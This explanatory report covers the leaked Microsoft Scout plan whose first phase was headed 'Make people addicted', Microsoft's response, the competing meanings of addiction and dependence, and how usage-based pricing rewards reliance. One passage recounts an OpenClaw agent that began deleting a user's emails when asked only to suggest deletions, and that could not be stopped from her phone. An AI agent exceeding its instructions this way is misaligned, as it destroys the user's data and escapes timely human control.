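# The Microsoft Scout leak and engagement-maximizing design in AI assistants

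## What the leaked Scout document said and how Microsoft responded

Microsoft Scout is an AI agent for office work, meaning an AI system that uses software to carry out tasks on a person's behalf, such as sending email or booking meetings. Microsoft announced it on June 2, 2026, at Build, its yearly conference for software developers. The same day, *Microsoft Wants to 'Make People Addicted' to its New AI Assistant* (Koebler and Maiberg, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, included extracts from an internal plan for the product. The plan had three phases, the first headed "Make people addicted." Two days later, news broke that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had told staff that this was "absolutely a non goal".

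The dispute concerns engagement and retention, which most software companies measure. Engagement is how often, how long and how intensively people use a product. Retention is the share of users who are still using it after a given time. High figures alone do not show whether people find a product useful or hard to stop using. Engagement-maximizing design means choosing features, or an AI model's behavior, because they increase measured use, whether or not users benefit. Social media feeds are the familiar example, while an agent for work is a less obvious one because an agent that does its job well might take up less of a person's day.

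### An agent that runs in the background

Microsoft's launch post presented Scout as the first of a new category of always-on agents, which it calls "Autopilots", that run in the background and act without a prompt each time. Scout connects to Microsoft's chat, email and file storage programs (Teams, Outlook, OneDrive and SharePoint) and to the messages, calendars and contacts in them. It can arrange meetings across time zones, prepare material for them, block out time before a deadline and flag stalled decisions. Users talk to it in Teams, and a desktop app gives it access to the browser and the computer itself.

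According to Microsoft's documentation, Scout can also start sub-agents that work on parts of a complex job in parallel. It comes with "skills", ready-made packages for common tasks such as editing Word or Excel files, and users can write their own and put them in a folder. Skills are a major part of the leaked plan.

Scout runs on OpenClaw, an open-source tool for making personal agents that went viral early in 2026. An OpenClaw agent can send its owner's email, edit a calendar or publish a blog post, which gives corporate IT departments good reason to worry. In March, according to Reworked, Nadella told a Morgan Stanley audience that he could not release OpenClaw from within Microsoft because it would be "considered Microsoft launching a virus." Much of the launch post is therefore about control. Each agent has its own identity in the customer's user directory, so administrators can trace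 what it did. It can reach only the resources the organization has approved, and the organization can require a person to sign off on sensitive actions.

Scout started as a side project of Omar Shahine, an executive who had spent nearly three decades at Microsoft. He used OpenClaw to build himself an assistant, which he named Lobster. Koebler and Maiberg, citing his blog, report that he showed it to an internal accelerator program and was told to turn it into a real product. The resulting effort, Project Lobster, aimed to bring OpenClaw into Microsoft 365 in a form that nontechnical people could use. Microsoft began testing a desktop version on its own staff in March under the name ClawPilot, which became Scout in June.

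### The plan and its first phase

The leaked document, "ClawPilot: Overview and Plan with Project Lobster", lists two authors, Shahine and another Microsoft executive, Jakob Werner. It must date from between March and the June launch, since it reports on the staff pilot. A note in it describes the text as "co-created turn-by-turn with AI. Human verified every sentence." This makes it hard to attribute the notorious heading to an AI draft that nobody had read.

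Shahine and Werner described ClawPilot as "a desktop personal assistant primarily built for knowledge workers". They intended it for people in finance, law, operations and human resources who "have never heard of OpenClaw and will never open a terminal", the text window where programmers type commands. The app would learn how these people work and, on their behalf, manage the calendar, sort the inbox, file expenses, prepare meetings and run recurring workflows. In a second internal document, quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Saying the Quiet Part Out Loud'*, the writers said the product differed from chatbots because "it keeps working when you are not watching."

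The phases appear under the subheading "ClawPilot Overall Plan". In phase one, headed "Make people addicted", the team was to keep shipping the standalone app, test its user experience, gain users and "build the skill and tool ecosystem that makes people depend on it daily." The authors added, "This is already happening organically." Koebler and Maiberg also found the line "Three phases from addictive app to agentic platform" in the internal documentation.

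Most of these instructions would fit any software launch, but the clause about daily dependence stands out. Under this plan, people would come to rely on ClawPilot because a growing stock of skills and tools would let it do more and more of their work. The extracts don't mention alerts, rewards or a charming personality, the devices the heading brings to mind. The plan is equally consistent with an ordinary wish to make a tool indispensable and a wish to make it hard to leave. Too little has been published to tell which the authors had in mind, or whether they drew the distinction at all.

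Shahine cited engagement and retention in the staff pilot as evidence that the approach was working. The pilot had shown "Daily Usage with High Retention and intensity of usage (chats, queries, workflows, skills)." According to the document, more than 1,000 employees, including Nadella, were using ClawPilot, and it had become "one of the most requested internal tools at Microsoft" with "No formal announcement, no marketing, no org-wide push."

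A Microsoft feature on the Project Lobster team gives some support for the enthusiasm. It quotes Shahine as saying that more colleagues turned up with ideas and code than he had seen on any other project in the company. But the claim about retention is weaker than it sounds. The extracts give no percentage or period, so "high retention" cannot be compared with anything. The pilot users were also employees of a technology company who, according to the document, had started using the tool without being pushed by management. People who seek out a product tend to keep using it, so their habits are a poor guide to those of an accountant whose employer installs it.

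### The responses inside and outside Microsoft

The two Microsoft employees who spoke anonymously to Koebler and Maiberg disagreed about how much the wording mattered. One, who was familiar with ClawPilot, called it "very troubling". This employee saw growing addiction to chatbots and agents, considered addiction "something no product should be making a part of its build strategy", and felt the document was "saying the quiet part out loud". The other was less concerned, and suggested that every major technology company ultimately wants addictive software and that, luckily, "Microsoft is pretty bad at making addicting products" compared with some of its competitors. Two employees cannot represent the whole workforce, but in the remarks quoted, neither took the phrase for a joke or doubted that the document was real.

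On Thursday, June 4, the technology news site The Information reported Nadella's reaction, a message he had written to staff. It went to about 50 top engineers, according to *Satya Nadella publicly torches a VP's plan to make Microsoft's AI agent deliberately addictive*, The Decoder's summary of that report. Nadella wrote that addiction was "absolutely a non goal" and that "If anything we are doing the exact opposite." He said AI should empower people and add real value to human endeavor and to economic growth, and that Microsoft's teams should be clear about that. Of the leak, he wrote, "Not sure what this document is or who is writing and leaking this nonsense!" He suggested that those responsible "may want to go work elsewhere".

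His message linked to Futurism's retelling of the story instead of the original report. *In Leaked Document, Microsoft Plots How to Get People "Addicted" to Its AI* (Landymore, 2026) opens with a joke about "some copywriter at Microsoft" who was in for a scolding. If Nadella had read only this article, his puzzlement about who wrote the document is a little easier to understand.

Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw also gave a statement to The Information. *Microsoft literally wants to 'make people addicted' to AI* (Simons, 2026) reproduces the version that Microsoft sent to the site Android Authority. In that version, Microsoft said it had built Scout to help people get their work done better and was "not encouraging dependency". It said the goal was "more time back", not more screen time. The rest of the statement covers Microsoft's principles for responsible AI, a careful rollout, and "clear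 choice and control" for users.

Microsoft's remark about screen time is consistent with the leaked plan, because an always-on agent works while its user is away from the screen. Someone could give Scout a dozen jobs a day, be unable to manage without it, and still spend less time at a screen than before. But Microsoft's claim that it was not encouraging dependency contradicts the plan, in which Shahine and Werner wrote that the skills and tools should make people "depend on it daily". Simons found the statement hard to reconcile with the document, even for a tool that is supposed to cut screen time. Microsoft did not try to reconcile them, for instance by saying that the team used "addicted" to mean "enthusiastic".

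404 Media's *Satya Nadella ‘Not Sure’ Who Said Microsoft Wanted to Make Addictive AI* pointed out that the site's first article had named the authors. Shahine, whose title was "Corporate Vice President of Microsoft Scout", had conceived and pitched the product and announced it on Microsoft's own blog. The site concluded that Nadella either could not read or did not know what was going on with some of his company's most prominent products.

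404 Media also objected to how Microsoft handled its questions. Before publication, its reporters told Microsoft they were writing about the phrase "make people addicted" and asked for comment and context. Microsoft sent a link to the launch announcement and did not address the phrase. It then criticized the report to its staff and gave its statement to another outlet.

The rebuttal is convincing on authorship. Shahine's press page confirms much of the background, including his role, the names Project Lobster and ClawPilot, and Werner's part in building Scout. But this doesn't show that Nadella had approved the plan or even seen it. He used ClawPilot, if the document is right, but he could have done so for months without reading its strategy papers. The simplest explanation is that the executive in charge of Scout put his name to the goal, and the chief executive rejected it after learning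 of it from the press. What happened next inside the team would matter more than either man's wording. Nadella asked for clarity about the goal, but neither his message nor the statement mentions changing the plan or replacing daily use as the measure of success.

### What outsiders can check

There is little reason to doubt that the document is genuine. Microsoft did not dispute its authenticity in either response. Nadella said he did not know what it was but did not call it a forgery, and his complaint about people "writing and leaking" it implies that someone at Microsoft wrote it. Microsoft also said in its launch post that employees had been using an early desktop version of Scout, which corroborates part of the document's setting.

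It is unclear how much the leaked document proves, because the public knows its text only through 404 Media, whose reporters saw it and quoted from it. Futurism, Android Authority, IBTimes UK and The Decoder all took the wording from that report, so they don't independently confirm it. The Information did its own reporting on Nadella's message. Readers therefore have only a heading, a few sentences and some phrases from the document, and must trust the journalists' choice of what to quote.

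The least is known about the later phases. Koebler and Maiberg described them in one sentence, saying the plan was to connect ClawPilot to other AI tools and eventually add new features. No one outside Microsoft and 404 Media knows whether the document continues in the same vein there, or whether it mentions protecting users from overuse.

The extracts show that the people leading Scout wrote down daily dependence as an aim and cited heavy use as a sign of success. They do not list addictive features or show whether the software that customers later received had any. They also do not show that any user became addicted in a medical sense, or even used ClawPilot more than they wanted to. The document's remark that it was "already happening organically" is an interpretation of usage data that nobody has published.

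### From Scout to Autopilot

Scout reached few customers at first. In June, Microsoft offered it as an experimental release to a select group in private preview and to members of Frontier, its early-access program. An organization had to enroll, set policies in Intune, Microsoft's system for managing work devices, and formally opt in. Each user also needed a license for GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. Microsoft warned in its documentation that Scout's availability and capabilities might change.

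On September 25, Jared Spataro, Microsoft's chief marketing officer for AI at Work, announced a new version of the Copilot app with three parts. Home combines chat with an agent for single delegated tasks, Code lets people build small programs by describing them, and the third part is Autopilot. *Microsoft debuts new Copilot app* (Gibson, 2026), which also includes Spataro's text, calls Autopilot "a persistent, proactive and personal agent". *'A new OS for work'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Autopilot is Scout under a new name. Microsoft had coined the term in June for a whole category of agents but now used it for one product.

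ClawPilot was an app on the employee's own computer, whereas Autopilot runs in the cloud, has its own identity, memory and workspace, and keeps working when its user is away. The user gives it a name, a role and a goal. People can mention it in Teams or Outlook as they would a colleague. Microsoft charges for it by usage, separately from the standard Copilot license.

This path, from a standalone app to a component of Microsoft's main AI product, resembles the "agentic platform" part of the line "from addictive app to agentic platform". It isn't evidence that the team meant to make the app addictive, because a team with no such aim would have had the same reasons to move a promising desktop experiment into the cloud and into Copilot.

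Autopilot was due to enter a wider private preview at the end of September. On November 17, at Microsoft's Ignite conference, Spataro (2026) wrote in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* that it was beginning to roll out to Frontier customers that day. Autopilot was still in early access five and a half months after Scout's launch, while Home was generally available and Code was due to follow within weeks.

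## How commentators understood the word "addicted"

Almost everyone who wrote about the Scout plan objected to the phrase "Make people addicted", but for different reasons. Some worried about people who become attached to a chatbot and cannot stop using it. Others expected office workers to lose the ability to do their jobs without Scout, or to find themselves stuck with Microsoft. Many writers used "addicted", "dependent" and "habit-forming" more or less interchangeably, so readers can easily agree with a criticism of the plan without noticing which of these harms it refers to.

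### Habit, compulsive use, dependence and lock-in

A hypothetical example helps to distinguish these meanings. Helen, a credit controller at a building firm, gets customers to pay their invoices. She uses Scout every working day. It sorts her inbox overnight, drafts reminders to late payers and prepares her Monday meeting.

Helen's use of Scout is a habit if a cue sets it off with little deliberation, as when she sits down with her coffee and opens the overnight summary before thinking about what she needs. If she spends a week at another office, away from the cue, and starts her days differently without much effort, it was only a habit. Most people have dozens of habits like this and are glad of them.

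Compulsive use continues against a person's considered wishes, or despite harm. The test for Helen is whether she has tried to cut down and failed. If she checked on Scout's work at eleven every night, had resolved several times to stop, and was sleeping badly, her use would be compulsive even if each check took a minute. Clinicians look for more than this. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, an article on mental health apps, lists preoccupation, loss of control, tolerance (needing more for the same effect), withdrawal and continued use despite harm as features that compulsive AI use could share with other addictions.

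Dependence means that doing without the product now causes practical problems, whatever the person feels about it. One way to test for it is to take Scout away for a week. Helen may feel no craving and may even enjoy the quiet, but the reminders don't go out, because she no longer keeps the list of who owes what. She may simply return to the slower work she did before Scout, as she would if someone took away her spreadsheet. Or she may now do the job worse than she did before Scout, because she has forgotten the accounts or because her firm has given her twice as many. Both count as dependence, but only the second leaves her worse off than if she had never used Scout.

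Lock-in is dependence caused by the difficulty of switching to another product. Helen is locked in to Scout if she would refuse an equally good rival because she would have to rebuild her custom skills and teach the new agent about her customers. She can badly need an agent without being locked in to Scout, as long as she would readily switch to the rival. In an office, the employer usually chooses the product, so a firm can be locked in even if its staff would happily switch.

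Microsoft's usage records could look much the same in all these cases: one user, active five days a week, who never lapses.

Researchers have not settled on these distinctions either. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that researchers often used "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" interchangeably. One 2025 paper stated that AI dependency was now recognized as a form of behavioral addiction, while another from the same year stated that dependence is generally less severe than addiction. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues sorted the research into compulsive use, excessive reliance on AI for thinking, and emotional dependence.

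They also found questionnaires that mix these up. One scale combines "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" with "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". Helen would get a higher addiction score on that scale just for finding the product useful.

*Brainrot* (2026), a paper on addiction and the loss of skills, treats dependence as central to the broader notion of addiction rather than separating the two, and traces the link to the classification of alcohol use disorder as an addiction. On that view, a commentator who calls a dependent user an addict is not being careless. Keeping the terms apart is still useful in practice because the remedies differ. Fewer notifications might help Helen stop checking Scout at night, but they would not bring back her knowledge of the accounts. Letting her move her skills to a rival product would help only with lock-in.

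Little of the research covers people like her, either. More than half of the studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed were of college or university students. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 334 Reddit entries by people who described their own addictive chatbot use. It identified three types: escapist roleplay, companionship with a chatbot, and "epistemic rabbit holes", in which people are drawn to the pursuit of information. Delegating office work is not among them. This is only weak evidence that nobody uses a work agent compulsively, since the study appeared in January 2026, too early to capture many users of always-on agents.

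### What critics took the plan to mean

Koebler and Maiberg read the heading literally and wrote that the developers' "explicit goal" was to addict their users. Landymore interpreted the word more psychologically. He argued that chatbots' conversational language and their sycophancy, a tendency to flatter and agree with users, can make people unhealthily attached to them, and that the question is whether companies knowingly exploit this. He does not explain how this mechanism would work in an agent that mainly handles calendars and expenses.

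An article that does not mention Scout better supports reading "addicted" as compulsive use. In *Antrhopic's Fable 5 launched this week*, Kaul, who works at Microsoft, writes for product managers about the launch of a new AI model. She says she has "half-turned into an addict" and describes looking up after twelve hours spent getting an agent to work the way she intended, when she should have handed over the task and done something else. She explains that agents succeed on one run and fail on the next, and that unpredictable rewards also make slot machines hard to leave, and she concludes that "[n]obody has to engineer the addiction".

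Kaul's account comes close to describing compulsive use, because she disapproves of the hours she spends. But most of her trouble comes from building and configuring agents. Shahine and Werner meant ClawPilot for people who would never open a terminal, and those people have much less to tinker with.

John Walker, writing for the games site Kotaku, thought "addicted" clearly meant dependent rather than compulsive. He wrote that "no one was suggesting" people would sit at their desks for 18 hours a day, craving one more email. In his account, Microsoft had commercial reasons to put Scout into so many of its products that users came to rely on it daily, and would do so. On that reading, Microsoft's reply that it wanted less screen time missed the point.

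Walker is right that screen time is a poor measure of dependence, but "no one" is an overstatement, since Landymore had raised the same worry about attachment that Walker dismissed. Microsoft's statement also said the company was "not encouraging dependency", which addresses Walker's charge, though only by denying it.

Others drew the line between good and bad reliance differently. Barry (2026), in *Satya Nadella Called OpenClaw a 'Virus'*, quotes an AI researcher and two technology executives, none speaking as an addiction specialist. The researcher, John Licato of the University of South Florida, rejected the idea that "addictive" was standard product thinking. He defined addiction as "an extreme, often harmful dependence" and said that no software tool should aim at it and that a tool should leave its user better off on balance.

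Licato defines addiction as the far end of a scale, and the leaked extracts do not show how far along that scale the Scout team wanted to go. Helen could struggle through a week without Scout and still be better off for having it, and Licato would presumably not object to that. His standard is close to the one Nadella set for his staff when he wrote that AI should empower people and add real value.

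Laura Stash, an executive vice president at the company iTech, was more worried about what happens to professionals over time. She distinguished cognitive dependency, where people substitute AI for their own reasoning, from identity dependency, where they begin to define their effectiveness through the tool instead of their own judgment. She considered identity dependency the point of no return. By "we are addicted", she meant that people had become dependent and would not be able to go back easily. She argued that most Microsoft customers already depend on the company, so their job is to manage that dependence deliberately.

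Zbyněk Sopuch, chief technology officer of the data security firm Safetica, saw habitual use itself as a problem because more use puts more data at risk. This objection applies even if users are happy with the assistant.

IBTimes UK conflated two of the meanings when it wrote that Microsoft wanted an "indispensable, habit-forming utility". A product can easily be one without the other. Helen's morning summary is a habit she could drop. She may not be able to do without the reminders that Scout drafts overnight, even though they involve no habit on her part.

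*Microsoft's AI Assistant 'Scout' Designed to Foster User Addiction, Raising Harm Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, emphasizes psychological harm, including dependency and reduced autonomy. It lists the case as a hazard rather than an incident because there was no evidence that harm had occurred. That classification is sensible, but the text is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official views, so it adds little expert authority to the reading of "addicted" as compulsive use.

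### Comparisons with social media and Windows

The comparison with social media came up often, usually without much argument. The Decoder noted in one sentence that Nadella's rebuke came while social media platforms were facing criticism for addictive design. Simons went a little further, saying the plan did not surprise him because many social and AI platforms already use engagement as a key internal metric and change their features to keep people longer. He gave no examples, and he assumed that the companies want more of people's time, but time spent is not among the measures quoted from the Scout plan.

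In *Should AI Be Addictive?*, a post on his blog Battelle Media, John Battelle treats the language of addiction as a proxy for the advertising business model, which has fueled the technology industry's growth for decades. Microsoft is an odd culprit by that logic because, as Battelle points out, it has the smallest advertising business of the big technology companies and has been the least successful at creating addictive consumer apps.

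He was more concerned about the rest of the industry, particularly OpenAI, which he said was building an advertising platform largely modeled on Instagram's. He concluded that companies should not let the models of the social media era determine how they build AI products, and that Nadella was wise to distance himself from the plan. This is a good reason to worry about assistants funded by advertising, but a much weaker reason to worry about an agent that employers pay for.

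MediaPost's *Addiction Could Become Microsoft's Hidden Ad Metric* (2026) suggests that once people find and buy products through agents, attachment to a particular agent could become a measure that advertisers care about, as clicks and screen time have been. The idea is coherent but speculative. The quoted parts of the Scout plan do not mention advertising, and the tasks they describe are office administration.

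Other writers looked to Microsoft's past. Disassociated's *Microsoft wants users to be addicted to Scout, their AI personal assistant* (2026), a short blog post, claims that the company has long worked to make users dependent, and that Windows trapped them through "numerous lock-ins and lock-outs". The post does not name any of these or explain how Scout would add another. Notebookcheck, a technology site, asserted in a picture caption that Scout "is designed to bind users to Windows".

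Scout works on the mail, calendars and files in Microsoft 365, so any lock-in is more likely to involve those services than Windows. *Microsoft reveals strategy to "addict" users to new Scout AI agent* (2026), an analysis by the financial site TheStreet in the Miami Herald, was calmer about the prospect, calling lock-in a feature of every major software platform. It said the leak raised the question of whether Scout's builders saw reliance as a benefit for customers or for Microsoft. Helen's employer could reasonably buy Scout knowing that it would be hard to replace, if its work was worth the loss of bargaining power.

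### Whether "addicted" was product slang

On the most charitable reading, Shahine and Werner meant "addicted" only in the casual sense in which a reviewer calls a puzzle game addictive. People who make software often use the word for a useful product that people keep coming back to. Most of the instructions under the heading fit this reading well because they would suit any software launch.

Their remark that "This is already happening organically" also sounds better in context. In marketing, organic growth means growth without paid promotion, and elsewhere in the document the authors wrote that ClawPilot had "organically grown" without any marketing. They probably meant in both places that colleagues were taking up the tool because they wanted it.

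The two men's public statements support the same reading. According to Microsoft's feature about their team, thousands of employees downloaded ClawPilot within a couple of weeks. Werner describes his approach as "gravity", which means making a project so influential that people with new ideas want to join it, and Shahine compares this to "user pull". They are talking about attracting people, partly as collaborators. The team members also used the prototypes themselves throughout the day, and their first users included their colleagues and their chief executive, which would be unusual if they wanted to trap users.

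Microsoft did not make this defense in either of its responses. TheStreet's analysis in the Miami Herald gives a reason to doubt it. The analysis argues that "addicted" is not standard planning language, particularly for enterprise software, and that even social media, gaming and streaming companies that design for habitual use rarely describe the goal in clinical terms. That may be true of what companies put in writing, though the analysis offers no examples. Kaul, a product manager at Microsoft, did call herself an addict in print, but she did not mean it as praise, since she feared that her agent was making her less skilled.

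Nir Eyal's vocabulary is more of a problem for the slang defense. Eyal wrote *Hooked* (2014), a well-known guide to making products habit-forming, so he doesn't object to the aim itself. Yet his essay *Tech Companies: If You Create Addicts, You Need to Help Them* treats addiction as something a company might have to help its customers overcome. Shahine and Werner could have used the milder "habit-forming", but they chose "addicted" in a document that, according to its own note, a human had checked sentence by sentence. Still, people often use slang to exaggerate, and they write internal plans less carefully than press releases.

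The clause about daily dependence is a better test than the heading. If "addicted" were replaced with "enthusiastic", the heading would be harmless, but the team would still be building an ecosystem of skills and tools that "makes people depend on it daily". "Depend" can have a friendly sense, as when commuters depend on a train, and adding useful features is a respectable way to earn that kind of reliance. But the sentence presents dependence as the team's goal, without any condition that users should be better off or able to leave. The word "organically" doesn't add that condition, because it only describes how the reliance began, and people can willingly drift into arrangements that they later find hard to undo.

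The slang defense is therefore a good answer to the charge that Microsoft wanted compulsive users, since nothing in the extracts except the heading supports that charge. But dependence is still a stated aim. It is harder to tell whether lock-in was also an aim, because a large collection of skills makes a product both more useful and harder to leave.

The blogger ppb1701 (2026), in *They Said the Quiet Part Out Loud. Again*, expected Microsoft to call the phrase "casual internal shorthand", and replied that the team had proudly cited high retention as a sign of success. This reply is weak, because people also keep using tools they like. The blogger's main objection is stronger. The post grants that Scout had spread organically and that some people would find it useful, but objects to engineering dependency before building the safeguards. It quotes the document as describing security and compliance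 as "things to figure out moving forward".

As an example of the danger, ppb1701 describes what happened in February to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, whose job is to make AI systems safe. She gave an OpenClaw agent access to her inbox and told it to suggest what to delete, but it began deleting messages. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer to shut it down.

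The order matters because a firm that can no longer manage without an agent will struggle to stop using it if the safeguards prove inadequate. Microsoft had answered part of this objection by June, when it launched Scout with traceable identities, limits on access and human approval for sensitive actions. Those controls restrict what the agent can do to Helen's inbox, but her employer could not learn from them how well she could do her job without the agent.

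## How pricing and usage targets reward dependence

If Helen comes to depend on Scout, Microsoft's gain will vary with how it charges. It could sell her employer a fixed monthly license for each user (a "seat"), bill for the work the agent does, or show her advertising. Usage billing and advertising give Microsoft reasons to want her to hand Scout more tasks or spend more time with it. With a flat price, Microsoft would prefer that she hardly use Scout, as long as her employer kept paying.

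### Three ways to charge for an assistant

Every task an AI assistant performs costs its provider some computing time. A word processor is different, because an extra hour of typing costs the vendor almost nothing. Let *u* be the number of tasks a user gives the assistant in a month and *c* the average cost of serving one. Leaving out costs that don't vary with use, such as research and sales, the provider's monthly profit per user is roughly:

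- flat seat: *p* − *c* × *u*, where *p* is the monthly price
- usage billing: *m* × *u*, where *m* is the margin on each task (the charge minus the serving cost)
- advertising: *a* × *t* − *c* × *u*, where *t* is the user's attention in minutes and *a* is the advertising revenue per minute

The same amount of use can be profitable under usage billing and unprofitable under a flat price. Suppose each task costs the provider 10 cents to serve, and the provider can charge either $30 a month for a seat or 15 cents a task. If Helen gives the assistant 100 tasks a month, the provider makes $20 from the flat seat and $5 from usage billing. If she gives it 400, the provider loses $10 on the flat seat and makes $20 from usage billing. The flat seat stops being profitable at 300 tasks.

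Renewal changes this calculation because the provider earns a monthly profit only while the customer stays. A customer who renews each month with probability *r* stays for an average of 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) months. The table again uses invented numbers and assumes that heavier users are more likely to renew.

| Tasks per month | Chance of renewal | Average stay | Flat seat, total profit | Usage billing, total profit |
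|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 5 months | $100 | $25 |
| 200 | 95% | 20 months | $200 | $200 |
| 400 | 98% | 50 months | −$500 | $1,000 |

With usage billing, heavier users bring in more revenue because their monthly bills are larger and they stay customers longer. With a flat price, the most profitable customer in this table is the middle one, who uses the assistant enough to renew but not enough to be expensive to serve.

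The table omits an even more profitable flat-price customer, one who uses the assistant lightly but depends on it. Suppose Helen gives the assistant only 100 tasks a month but has forgotten how to do them herself, so her firm renews 98% of the time each month. The provider then makes $20 a month for an average of 50 months, or $1,000, ten times what it makes from the ordinary light user. A flat price therefore still rewards the provider for dependence, even though it gives the provider a reason to discourage heavy use.

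None of the formulas has a term for whether Helen benefits. Her benefit affects profit only by making her more likely to renew or use the assistant further, and difficulty in leaving can have the same effect.

Advertising pays a provider for users' attention, not for the work its assistant does. Suppose the provider earns 8 cents for each minute Helen looks at the assistant, and her 100 tasks a month take 200 minutes of her attention. After serving costs, it makes $6 a month. If she quadruples both the tasks and the minutes, it makes $24. But if she quadruples the tasks and lets the agent do the extra ones unwatched, it loses $24. An always-on agent that gives people "more time back", as Microsoft promised of Scout, is therefore poorly suited to on-screen advertising, and a provider that relied on advertising would do better to keep her talking.

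### How Microsoft came to charge for use

At the start of 2026, Microsoft charged a mostly flat price for its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Large customers paid $30 per user per month on top of their Microsoft 365 license. During the year, Microsoft added usage-based charges for longer jobs that people hand to an agent, starting on June 1 with GitHub Copilot, its assistant for programmers. In July it added them for Cowork, the part of Copilot that office workers use to delegate whole tasks.

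Foley (2026), in *Microsoft's Copilot Cowork Gets Model Choice Plus Usage-Based Billing*, explained that Cowork customers still need the $30 license and also pay for each task in Copilot Credits. The price depends on model use, retrieval of background information, calls to other tools, and running time. By September, according to Asböck (2026), in *Updates to the Copilot Premium pricing model*, the license still covered everyday use, while Cowork, Code, Autopilot and parts of Copilot in SharePoint drew on credits, so Scout's successor is billed by usage.

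Microsoft decided to turn on usage billing by default for Copilot Business, the license for customers with up to 300 seats. DeltaPulse's *Simplifying AI access* (2026), a copy of the notice to administrators, lists October and November for the rollout, but Microsoft later postponed the change to December 1. The default spending limit is 4,000 credits per user per month (Millward, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, 2026), and the IT firms that resell the licenses can set it to zero. If nobody changes the setting, a small firm can start paying for agents' work without anyone there deciding to.

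Microsoft's results support the point that heavier use lowers profit margins when customers pay a flat price per seat. On its earnings call of July 29, Microsoft (2026) reported that growing use of GitHub Copilot had hurt margins in its cloud division. Margins improved during the quarter, after usage-based pricing began in June. In the office software division, where usage-based pricing had not yet begun, Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said the gross margin percentage had "decreased slightly with increased M365 Copilot usage".

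One defense of the Scout team is that a company charging a flat price loses money on people who can't stop using its product, so Microsoft had little to gain from making people dependent. This defense applies to heavy use of Copilot before July. It may not apply to Scout even in that period, because the first users needed a GitHub Copilot license, and Microsoft had moved GitHub Copilot to usage billing the day before it announced Scout. It certainly doesn't apply to Autopilot, because Microsoft can earn more from it as customers delegate more.

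Nadella presents the meter as fair to customers. In October he told investors that it left "spending tied directly to the value these agents deliver". But the price of a Cowork task doesn't depend on its value. If an agent gets an amount wrong in one of Helen's reminders and has to redraft it, the extra computing adds to the bill, though the firm still ends up with one reminder. Spending follows value only to the extent that customers compare the bill with the results and cut back when they're disappointed.

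Microsoft does have reasons not to inflate customers' usage. Nadella also said he didn't want customers "token-maxxing", or maximizing the text their models process in ways that hurt performance. Spataro describes an automatic setting in Copilot that chooses a model to suit each task and spends less on easy tasks. This makes sense for a company that cares about renewals as well as this month's bill.

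### The adoption problem and the Andreou memo

Too few people wanted to pay for Microsoft's Copilot in early 2026. In January it had 15 million paid seats among 450 million commercial subscribers, or 3.3%, according to figures in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026). At about the same time, Nadella said Copilot was "becoming a true daily habit", as quoted in TechRadar's *Barely any Microsoft 365 users are actually paying for Copilot*.

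In early July Jacob Andreou, the executive in charge of Copilot, sent his staff a memo saying that the product had to "earn the right to exist" in customers' eyes. The Information, which saw the memo, reported that he planned to merge the consumer and enterprise apps, cut unwanted features and add agents that customers would pay extra for.

IDM's *Copilot overhaul after weak global adoption* credits the memo with reporting that fewer than 4.5% of the 450 million commercial seats had paid Copilot subscriptions, and that only 20 to 30% of those paid seats were used in a given week. The attribution is probably wrong. Herrera (2026), in *The 33-year-old executive Satya Nadella is trusting to save Microsoft's AI strategy*, had published the 4.5% figure days before the memo. Anyone could also derive it from Microsoft's disclosure of more than 20 million paid seats. Digital Trends' *Microsoft pushed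 Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* traces the weekly figure to unnamed "enterprise surveys", so its quality is hard to judge.

The figures imply that 4 to 6 million people used paid Copilot each week, about 1% of the commercial base. That excludes the free version, Copilot Chat, which many people use according to Windows Latest's *Copilot is everywhere in Windows 11* (2026). The estimate was also soon out of date, since Microsoft had more than 30 million paid seats by the end of July, 6 to 7% of the base.

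Nothing published shows that these numbers influenced the Scout plan, although a company with an assistant that few people open might well want a more addictive one. Shahine and Werner, who wrote the plan, could have known about the weak adoption, which had been public since January. Andreou did not help write the plan, and his memo came a month after the leak. The memo's remedies are also fairly ordinary. CXM's *Copilot Now Has to Earn Its Keep, Microsoft Tells Staff* (2026) reports that Andreou wanted Copilot to focus on "real work" and was cutting features including Copilot Podcasts and Copilot Labs.

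Andreou's career also invites suspicion, but his time at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, is weak evidence that he wants office workers to open Copilot more than is good for them. He led product at Snap and surely knows how to get people to open an app every day. The Next Web's *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot* says he spent eight years there, helping it grow from 80 million to 360 million daily users, and then backed consumer AI startups at the venture capital firm Greylock. He had been at Microsoft for about a year when the company put him in charge of the Copilot experience in March, in *Announcing Copilot leadership update* (2026).

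### Daily use as a target

Microsoft gives investors many measures of use, most of them relative. In July it said that conversations per user had nearly doubled in a year and that average weekly engagement was "on par with Outlook and Teams". It also said that new customers were reaching "high usage" within days instead of months. High usage means that more than 80% of a customer's users are active in a month. In October, according to the *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Nadella reported that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year. The number of automated tasks had nearly doubled since July.

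Law (2026) pointed out in *Copilot's Weekly Engagement Now Matches Outlook and Teams* that Nadella gave no figure for the comparison with Outlook and Teams, so outsiders couldn't check it. Microsoft had also changed its measure. In January it had spoken of daily users of the Copilot app, a different product from the office version. The rapid growth could well be real, but growth rates alone don't show how many people use Copilot or how much they rely on it.

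Managers have good reasons to watch usage figures. A product that hardly anyone returns to is probably not much good. A customer on a yearly contract may be unhappy for months before it cancels, but a fall in daily use shows up within the week. The figures can also help a team decide which features to drop.

Making daily use the goal can reward dependence as well as usefulness. Suppose a manager has to raise the number of people who open Scout each day. She could make its overnight summaries more accurate, send users alerts at eleven at night, or have Scout keep the list of who owes what, so that users have to open it to do their jobs. Any of these might raise the number, and her report would look the same whichever she chose. The pilot figures in the leaked plan don't distinguish between these reasons for use either.

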